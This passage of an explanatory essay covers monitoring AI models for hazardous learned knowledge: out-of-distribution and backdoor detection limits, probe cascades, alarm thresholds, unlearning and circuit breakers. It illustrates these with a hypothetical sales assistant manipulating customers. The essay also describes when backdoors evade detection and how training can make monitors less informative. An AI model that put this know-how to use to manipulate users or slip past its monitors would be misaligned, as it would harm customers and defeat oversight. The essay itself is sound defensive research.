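Which mistake the shop makes depends on when staff collected the trusted conversations. If they collected them before the assistant learned the bias, every harmless fact it has learned since will also look anomalous. If they collected them afterwards, the bias may look normal. Updating the set after each training run reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss hazardous facts, because any that one check misses become part of the standard for the next.

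Even someone who perfectly understood the model's internals could not tell from them that a fact is forbidden. Suppose a consumer advice service uses an exact copy of the shop's assistant and wants it to have learned about the bias so that it can warn people. The two models have the same weights and the same activations on any given input. A detector given only these and the same trusted examples must return the same result for both organisations, and that result will be wrong for one of them. The two cases differ in what each developer has decided to allow, so someone has to give the detector that information.

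The two-sensor idea could still help with the *use* of a fact. The shop's two sensors might be whether the customer accepts the price and whether the customer is still happy with the purchase a month later. A product that suits the customer leads to both, even if the assistant recommended it for a new reason. The bias explains only why the customer accepts the price. If the assistant's plan also included a separate effort to keep the customer happy, such as a reassuring message a week later, the two sensors would agree for an unusual reason and the test might flag it. The test of half-finished plans is less useful here because asking a customer to add up a bill is a single step.

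### Learning from normal examples alone

Several theorems set limits on what a detector can learn from normal examples alone. They concern out-of-distribution inputs, but an "input" here can be any list of numbers, including activations, so they apply to most detectors researchers have built.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a single algorithm can succeed in every situation it might face. Each situation has a source of normal inputs and a source of anomalous ones, and the algorithm gets samples only from the normal source. They call detection learnable if, as the number of samples grows, the algorithm's error rate approaches that of the best available rule, at a speed that holds for all the situations.

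If those include every possible situation, detection is not learnable, because normal and anomalous sources can overlap. When both can produce exactly the same activations, any rule will misclassify those activations from at least one source. The better label for them depends on how common anomalies are, which can't be estimated from normal samples. The shop and the advice service are an extreme case, because a permitted use and a forbidden one can produce identical activations.

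The second impossibility result holds even if the two sources never overlap. It uses the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of rules is, defined as the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. Rules of the form "flag any score above a threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can flag or pass any single score but can never flag the lower of two scores and pass the higher. When a learner has labelled examples of both kinds, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that it can learn. Fang and colleagues proved that this guarantee fails when the learner has only normal examples. Their proof makes two mild assumptions: for every input, some available rule would flag it, and there is no limit to how many different inputs a rule can accept as normal. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution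 Detection* (2024), proves similar results for AUROC, so ranking inputs instead of setting a threshold does not avoid the problem.

These theorems rule out a universal detector but not a specialised one. Detection can be learnable when there are finitely many possible inputs and the rules are flexible enough. It can also be learnable with finitely many possible normal sources if, for each source, a single rule comes close to the lowest possible error both on normal inputs and on every kind of anomaly that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different algorithms.

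Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition by letting the number of samples needed depend on the situation, so it doesn't have to be known in advance. Detection is still not always learnable when the only guarantee is that the sources don't overlap, even with no restriction on the rules. It becomes learnable if a gap of known size separates normal inputs from anomalous ones. The detector can then accept every input within that distance of a trusted example and flag the rest. As the trusted set grows, the accepted region comes to cover nearly all normal inputs and never includes an anomalous one. Detection is also learnable without a gap if one of the sources has a smooth density, meaning that its inputs can't go from common to absent abruptly.

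The shop's conversations probably wouldn't have such a gap if the bias affects some messages only slightly. A backdoor that is either on or off is more likely to create one.

All these limits assume that the detector has no examples of the anomaly, so they don't apply to a probe fitted to labelled examples.

### Unusual by which measure?

Many detectors flag inputs from regions where normal examples are sparse. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showed that which regions count as sparse depends on how the inputs are represented, even for a detector that uses the exact density of normal inputs.

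If an invertible function f rewrites each input x as z = f(x), no information is lost, but the density changes:

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

This formula is for a single number. For a list of numbers, the derivative becomes a determinant that measures how much f stretches the space around x. Density falls where f spreads the inputs out and rises where it squeezes them together.

Suppose normal inputs lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so the first input looks more unusual. If we record z = x⁴ instead, each density is divided by the derivative, 4x³. The first input then has a density of 0.2/0.004 = 50 and the second about 1.8/2.916 = 0.62, so the second looks more unusual, although the inputs are the same.

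Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any ranking of the inputs, some invertible rewriting of them makes the densities follow that ranking. When each input has two or more numbers, a rewriting can even swap the densities of a normal input and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Their proofs assume that the inputs are continuous and that every possible input has positive density under the normal source.

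The Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness, because it ranks inputs as a bell-shaped density would. Rotating or uniformly stretching the activations doesn't affect the distance, but nonlinear changes do, and a network makes them at every layer. This may partly explain why a detector can work at one layer and fail at another.

The developer can avoid the problem by dividing the density of normal inputs by the density of a chosen background. Any rewriting changes both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In the example, with a background spread evenly over x, the ratios are 0.2 and 1.8 before and after the change. However, the developer has to specify what anomalies are likely to look like. For the shop, the background could be messages from copies of the assistant that exploit harmless invented biases. The detector would then flag messages that look something like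 manipulation, rather than anything rare.

### A game between attacker and defender

The theorems so far treat the detector as something that sees only samples. ARC's plan is to give it the model's weights as well, and Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied how much this helps. They define a game with four steps:

1. An attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function that answers yes or no.
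2. Chance picks one input from that source as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function that gives the other answer on the trigger and differs from the original on at most a small share r of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the complete description of the function.

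The trigger in the second step has to be random because, if attackers could choose it, the two functions could be interchangeable and nothing would show which was the original.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning depends on d, the VC dimension of the functions that the attacker may use:

best chance = max(½, 1 − c·d·r)

Here c is a factor that stays within fixed limits. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, d·r is 0.001 and the defender almost always wins. If the backdoor changes one answer in 1,000, d·r is 1 and the defender may do no better than guessing.

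Counterintuitively, rarer backdoors are therefore easier to detect. This is because a function with one isolated exception is unusual in its class. The defender can train a new function on the suspect function's answers to a small random sample of inputs, then check its answer on the suspicious input. The sample will probably miss the altered answers, so the new function tends to behave like the original function before the backdoor was added. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

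Little of this guarantee applies to the shop. A large network has an enormous VC dimension, so r would have to be tiny, but the bias might affect every conversation that involves a sum. The fresh copies could also pick up the bias if they learned from the assistant's own messages. Christiano and colleagues have a similar worry about deceptive models, because relearning repeats the kind of process that may have produced the deception.

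The defender in this theorem may also need an impractical amount of time. If it is limited to a reasonable (polynomial) amount, whether it can succeed depends on the class of functions. A defender can efficiently protect any class that an algorithm can efficiently learn.

Decision trees are easier still, at least when every input is equally likely. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. In a tree with 1,000 possible endings, a random input has less than one chance in a million of taking 30 questions or more. If a backdoor changes fewer than one answer in 2⁶⁰, its trigger almost always takes at least 30, because a shorter series would pick out too many other inputs. The defender can therefore count the questions and flag any input that takes 30 or more.

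This is a small but complete case of mechanistic anomaly detection, because the defender looks only at how the function reached its answer. Nobody has a comparable measure for neural networks, and checking each part separately may not be enough. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every part receives only ordinary patterns of inputs, even when the trigger is present.

### Whether the hardest limit still holds

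Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence works in general for small logical circuits, a class broad enough to represent neural networks of practical size. Unlike the other theorems, this one depends on two assumptions from cryptography, a field in which results from AI models have contradicted several expectations in 2026.

The first assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved this for any function (Quanta Magazine, *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography*, 2022). The second assumption is that programs can be obfuscated efficiently, so that no one can tell in reasonable time which of two equivalent programs an obfuscated version came from. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to do this if several well-studied problems are as hard as they seem.

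AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that certain problems take exponential time to solve. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports the two companies' announcements, and NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* adds that their published proofs include versions in Lean, a system for checking proofs formally. The theorem still holds, because it needs problems that take more than polynomial time, which can be far less than exponential time. But the disproof removes one possible justification for the first assumption, since *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* had set out conditions under which the hypothesis would imply that a form of one-way function exists.

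Anthropic's lattice algorithm doesn't refute either assumption, because it needs a quantum computer, applies only to certain structured lattices and still takes more than polynomial time. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, notes more generally that weakening a hardness assumption does not necessarily break the systems built on it. The undisclosed weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found are harder to judge. Breaking one candidate for a one-way function would leave the others, but if a weakness affected one of the problems behind the 2021 construction, researchers might need a new basis for obfuscation.

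A proof that P equals NP would remove this limit. One-way functions could not exist, an algorithm could in principle learn small circuits efficiently, and a defender could then protect them efficiently too. Whether P equals NP is still an open question, so the limit stands for now but remains unproved.

It is also a worst-case limit. Christiano and colleagues think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation their proof uses, although a trained network may be hard to read in a looser sense. They add that a developer has access to the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks. In their construction, a defender who had seen how the attacker built the altered function could easily find the trigger. For much the same reason, ARC now plans to watch models as they train.

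## Setting the threshold and acting on an alarm

Suppose an AI system handles a million conversations and ten of them involve the hazardous fact. A detector that catches 95% of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about ten true alarms and 10,000 false ones. A person who reads every flagged conversation will find the fact in roughly one of every 1,000.

If p is the share of conversations that involve the fact, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

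precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

When p is this small, the false positive rate f matters far more than the detection rate d. Raising d from 95% to 100% adds half a real alarm on average, while cutting f from 1% to 0.001% reduces false alarms from 10,000 to ten. About half of all alarms are then real.

False alarms are a bigger problem when more conversations arrive each day. The shop has 500 conversations a day, so it would get five false alarms, which one person could read. But over a year that person would see about 1,800 false alarms and fewer than two real ones, and would probably stop reading carefully. A service with a million conversations a day would need over 100 full-time reviewers if each alarm took five minutes to review.

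### What a good AUROC is worth

Most of the studies described so far report an AUROC, which doesn't depend on how rare the hazard is. To convert it into a detection rate, we can assume that the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow two bell curves of equal width. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Then

gap = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

detection = Φ(gap − Φ⁻¹(1 − f))

where the gap is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. For an AUROC of 0.98 the gap is 2.90. A threshold that flags 1% of normal cases lies 2.33 standard deviations above the normal average. That is 0.58 below the anomalous average, so the detector catches 72% of anomalies.

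| AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.98 | 72% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 74% |

At a false positive rate of 0.01%, a detector would still raise 100 false alarms in the million conversations. If its AUROC were 0.98, it would catch two of the ten real cases at that rate. The detector in the opening example would need an AUROC of about 0.998 to catch 95% of real cases with a 1% false positive rate.

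Real scores may not follow bell curves. For the agent monitor that Gao tested, the formula predicts 64% detection at 5% false positives, but the monitor detected nothing. The developer therefore has to measure detection at the threshold the alarm will use. Confirming a very low false positive rate takes a lot of data. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless cases, we can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below about 3/n. The shop's 500 trusted conversations could show a rate below 0.6%, but showing a rate below 0.01% would take 30,000 conversations.

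Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested directly what happens when positive cases become rare. Their detectors had to decide from a Gemma model's activations whether a passage involved a given concept, and each test covered 500 concepts. At first, half the passages involved the concept. The researchers then added 3,600 passages without it, which brought the share down to about 1%. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision with recall (another name for the detection rate):

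F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In figures that Zhong and Raghunathan quote, the F1 of sparse autoencoders fell from 0.702 to 0.239 when the share of positive passages dropped from half to 1%. For a method that uses the direction in which the activations vary most, it fell from 0.695 to 0.038. The detectors were the same in both settings. Even the higher scores were poor, because flagging every passage gives an F1 of 0.667 when half of them are positive. At 1% positive, doing so gives about 0.02.

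Part of the autoencoders' weakness came from how the researchers chose which feature to read. The AUROC averaged 0.695 when they relied on the feature's existing description, and 0.917 when they used labelled examples to pick the feature, close to the 0.940 of an ordinary linear probe. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that choosing features with labelled data also made autoencoders much better at steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations. A developer without examples of the hazard can't choose features this way, or choose the threshold that maximises F1, as *AxBench* did for every method. And a hazard that makes up 1% of cases is still 1,000 times as common as one that makes up ten in a million.

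### Cheap checks followed by expensive ones

A cascade can reduce false alarms. A monitor that uses little compute examines every conversation, and a check that uses more compute examines only the conversations it flags. In the opening example, the first monitor flags about 10,000 conversations. If the second check confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the others, eight or nine real alarms remain alongside about 100 false ones. About one alarm in 13 is then real, instead of one in 1,000.

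This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both flag any conversation that contains a sum, the second check will confirm most of the false alarms. A cascade also can't catch a case that the first check missed.

Two AI companies described cascades of this kind in January 2026. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The cascade accepts requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above a higher one, and sends the rest to a language model to decide. With about 8% of requests going to the language model, the cascade made fewer errors on a weighted measure than the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. It cost roughly a fiftieth as much to run, because the probe uses activations that Gemini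 computes anyway. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed.

Used alone, the probe that the researchers selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. It missed 8.6% of short harmful requests. When harmful requests were placed in very long inputs, a linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99% of them, because thousands of harmless tokens diluted the signal. The selected probe, which uses the highest average score over any ten neighbouring tokens, missed 3%. A company that set its threshold on short chats could likewise miss harmful requests when a customer pastes in a long document.

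Anthropic's system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, looks for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude's activations as it writes and keeps a running average of the score, so that one odd word does not set it off. When the average crosses a threshold, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

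final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The researchers ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic on for further checking, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on all the traffic.

The probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. This is more encouraging than EleutherAI's attempts to combine anomaly detectors, perhaps because a probe on one model's activations and another model reading the text have less in common than two anomaly detectors do. Still, flagging 0.05% of a million conversations would produce 500 flags, and if only ten of the million were harmful, at least 490 of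 those flags would be wrong.

These systems detect harmful content while someone is using the model, not whether the model has learned a fact, and their developers had thousands of labelled examples of what to look for. The same is true of SIREN, a detector that Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LLM Safety From Within*. It trains a small classifier on the most informative activations in every layer. On seven collections of harmful and harmless text, its average F1 score was 86.7 out of 100, compared with 83.4 for a specialised safety model built from the same base. It can also score text as a model writes it.

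A follow-up by two of the same researchers, *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026), suggests that such detectors perform worse on unfamiliar hazards. The researchers trained a similar detector on records of AI agents using software tools. It scored 86.2 when its training data included examples from each of the six test collections, but averaged 65.7 when the collection being tested was left out. They also found that harmful content and unsafe tool use lie along almost unrelated directions in the activations, so a monitor for one is a poor substitute for a monitor for the other. A content monitor is likely to be even worse at detecting that a model has learned something.

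### When a halt is worth its cost

Halting on an alarm makes sense if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the expected cost of halting for nothing:

precision × cost of a miss > (1 − precision) × cost of a false halt

With 10,000 false alarms for every 9.5 real ones, halting on every alarm from the cheap monitor is worthwhile only if a miss costs over 1,000 times as much as a false halt. Suppose a manipulated customer costs the shop £200 in refunds and goodwill, and an interrupted conversation costs £1. Halting would then save an average of 19p per alarm and cost almost £1. Of the alarms that the expensive check confirms, about 8% are real, so halting on one saves an average of about £16 and costs 92p. The shop should therefore use the cheap monitor only to trigger the expensive check, and halt the assistant when both agree.

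Kramár and colleagues made a similar judgement when they set their threshold, giving a percentage point of false positives on ordinary requests ten times the weight of a percentage point of missed attacks. Ordinary requests are far more common than attacks, so a point of false positives covers many more requests than a point of misses. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, then in a million requests a point of false positives means about 10,000 wrong flags, and a point of misses means an average of a tenth of a missed attack. At that base rate, their weights treat one missed attack as being as bad as 10,000 false alarms.

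False alarms are much less of a problem for a monitor that checks what a model knows after each training update. Suppose the shop updates its assistant weekly and about one update in 50 would teach it the bias. Over 50 updates, a test with 95% detection and 1% false positives would raise an average of 0.95 true alarms and 0.49 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be real. A false alarm also does little harm, because the shop can keep using the previous version while staff investigate, but a miss is serious because every later conversation runs on an assistant that knows the bias. This favours a sensitive threshold.

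But the shop can't know in advance that one update in 50 is dangerous, and 50 updates are too few to measure a 1% false positive rate. It could estimate that rate by running the same test on a few hundred invented claims, like those suggested earlier for measuring drift. The advantage also shrinks if each update involves many separate comparisons.

### Removing what the model has learned

Halting prevents a model from using a fact but leaves the fact where it is. What removes it depends on how it arrived.

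| How the fact arrived | What removes it | How it can return |
|---|---|---|
| Training documents stated it | Going back to an earlier copy and retraining without the documents | Later training data states it again |
| The model read it in context | Clearing the context and any saved notes | Another search finds the same page |
| The model inferred it during training | Going back to an earlier copy and leaving out the evidence, if anyone can identify it | The remaining data supports the same inference |
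| The model inferred it while at work | Clearing the context and any saved notes | The model works it out again |

Clearing the context is the easiest of these and takes effect immediately. It also destroys the evidence, so the developer should first save a record of the conversation and the activations that triggered the alarm. That record contains the fact, or at least a clue to it, and has to stay out of future training data.

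Returning to an earlier copy of the model, called a checkpoint, discards any useful training that came after it. A test that catches the fact 95% of the time may have missed it at the check before the alarm, so the developer should test several earlier checkpoints and allow a margin when deciding how far back to go. Resuming training on the same data would teach the model the fact again. If the developer has already published the model's weights, it can't recall the copies other people have downloaded.

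Retraining without the source is the most thorough response because, as O'Brien and colleagues found, a model that never learned a subject is slow to learn it later. But if the model inferred the fact from thousands of harmless sales transcripts, the shop might have to give up all the transcripts.

### How long erasure lasts

Retraining a large model from scratch is often too expensive, so researchers have developed methods, usually called unlearning, to erase knowledge from a finished model. Some methods train the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. Another, RMU, pushes the model's activations on the unwanted subject towards a random direction so that later layers can't use them.

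*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test of whether such methods delete knowledge or hide it. Researchers erase a set of facts, retrain the model on some of them, and then ask about the rest. If the model can now answer questions about the facts left out of the retraining, those facts must still have been in its weights. In an earlier test of this kind by Deeb and Roger, leading methods had recovery rates above 88%.

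*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, also reports that training an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples brought back most of its hazardous abilities. It cites the conclusion that existing methods mostly obscure knowledge, much as training a model to refuse does. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a small number of related examples restored the erased knowledge completely, and that retraining on one hazardous subject could bring back another, but unrelated examples restored nothing in its tests. The results probably differ because the erasure methods and amounts of retraining were different. In either case, the shop should test for the bias again after every update, including updates that seem unrelated to it.

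Erasure has improved somewhat. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) erased a tenth of a dataset from models, then trained them again on a tenth of the erased data. It measured how much of the opening of an erased answer a model needed to reproduce the rest. For every erasure method tested, a new way of updating the weights made the answers harder to recover. With the best method, the model stayed close to one that had never trained on the erased data. The never-trained model reproduced little of that data throughout, which further supports retraining from scratch without the data where the developer can afford it.

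A developer that keeps control of the weights can also easily repair a weak erasure. None of the erasure methods in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) survived further fine-tuning. But the developer can save the weight changes made by the erasure and add them again later. Doing so reduced the hazardous knowledge even in models that had since trained directly on the erased material. The developer could reapply the changes after each update and then run its puzzles and probes.

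If the model fails a puzzle that requires the knowledge, the knowledge may have been erased or only hidden. Retraining a spare copy of the model briefly on neighbouring facts and checking whether the bias returns would be more informative.

### Facts that a model can derive again

Erasing a fact perfectly can still fail if the model knows other facts that imply it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. A model that has forgotten this may still know that Xavier Ross is her husband and Wyatt's father. Under the dataset's rules, those two facts imply that Wyatt is her child.

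They call a fact k deeply unlearned if it no longer follows from what remains:

k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R)

Here K is everything the model knew, U is what the erasure removed, R is a set of rules of inference, and Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts under those rules. The researchers tested this by inventing 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and writing 48 rules connecting the relationships. They tried four erasure methods on four language models. The methods could remove the target fact itself without much damage. But to stop it from being derivable from the remaining facts, the methods either removed too little or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts for a single target.

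Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, choose the supporting facts more carefully than earlier work did. They search a model for chains of facts that lead to the target, using its answers and the Jacobian lens, which finds relevant names that the model does not mention. Among the sets of facts whose removal would break every chain, they then look for the one in which the model has the least total confidence.

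Suppose two chains lead to the shop's bias. One rests on facts in which the assistant's confidence is 0.9 and 0.6, and the other on facts at 0.8 and 0.7. Removing the lowest-confidence fact from each chain breaks both, and the removed confidence totals 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. If the chains share a fact with confidence 1.0, removing that fact alone breaks both with a lower total. In tests on two models with about 30 billion weights, using facts from the Harry Potter books, this method produced much deeper forgetting than erasing the targets alone and did less damage than erasing every supporting fact.

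The method can break only the chains that the search finds. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) warns that knowledge can seem gone when a question takes one form but still be recoverable through related facts or several steps of inference. Models that reason at length before answering can also reconstruct the missing information in their written reasoning, so *REDaCT* (2026) requires erasure to cover that reasoning as well as the final answer.

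Family relationships follow strict rules, but the link between mental arithmetic and prices is a statistical pattern that the assistant could find again in any large set of sales records. A good sales assistant also has legitimate uses for the facts that support it, such as how people divide their attention. If the assistant has to know those facts, no erasure will permanently prevent it from relearning the bias, and the shop has to control how the assistant uses the bias.

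### Responses that need no alarm

The method that Zou and colleagues named circuit breaking in 2024 controls use in this way. It builds the response into the model's weights. Training uses two sets of examples, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations. For each example, the researchers compare the activations h of the original model with the activations h′ of the model in training, and minimise

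loss = c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful examples + c₂ · ‖h − h′‖ on ordinary ones

The harmful part of the loss pushes the cosine similarity towards 0, which moves the model's activations on harmful answers away from their original values until they no longer produce those answers. The ordinary part keeps the rest of the model's processing as it was. Training starts with all the weight on the harmful part and gradually shifts to weighting both parts equally. After training, a model that starts to write a harmful answer tends to stop partway or write nonsense.

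Llama 3 8B's average rate of compliance with harmful requests across ten test conditions fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The model's score on a standard test of conversation fell only from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. The method requires no extra computation when the model runs, and its changes are included if the developer publishes the weights.

However, the developer gets no score, no record of which conversation caused the interruption, and no sign that the model has learned something it shouldn't have. A false positive appears only as a garbled answer, which the customer may not complain about. O'Brien and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning can wear away the protection.

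Another reason the method would suit the shop badly is that its harmful examples would have to be sales messages that exploit the bias, so the developer would have to put the hazardous fact into the training data. Those messages might also look so much like ordinary ones that lowering one part of the loss would raise the other.

Training the model to stop setting off the alarm can make the monitor less informative.

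Zhong and Raghunathan describe a response that acts automatically and still leaves a record. When their monitor finds unusual activity along a direction u in the activations a, it can remove that component before the next layer uses them:

a_new = a − (a · u)u

If a is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model continues to run, and the developer can log which direction triggered the change and in which conversation. This is less disruptive than a halt when the alarm is false, though the model also loses anything harmless it was representing along the same direction. If the assistant has just read the fact in a search result, the monitor may have no direction to remove, because its directions come from changes to the weights.
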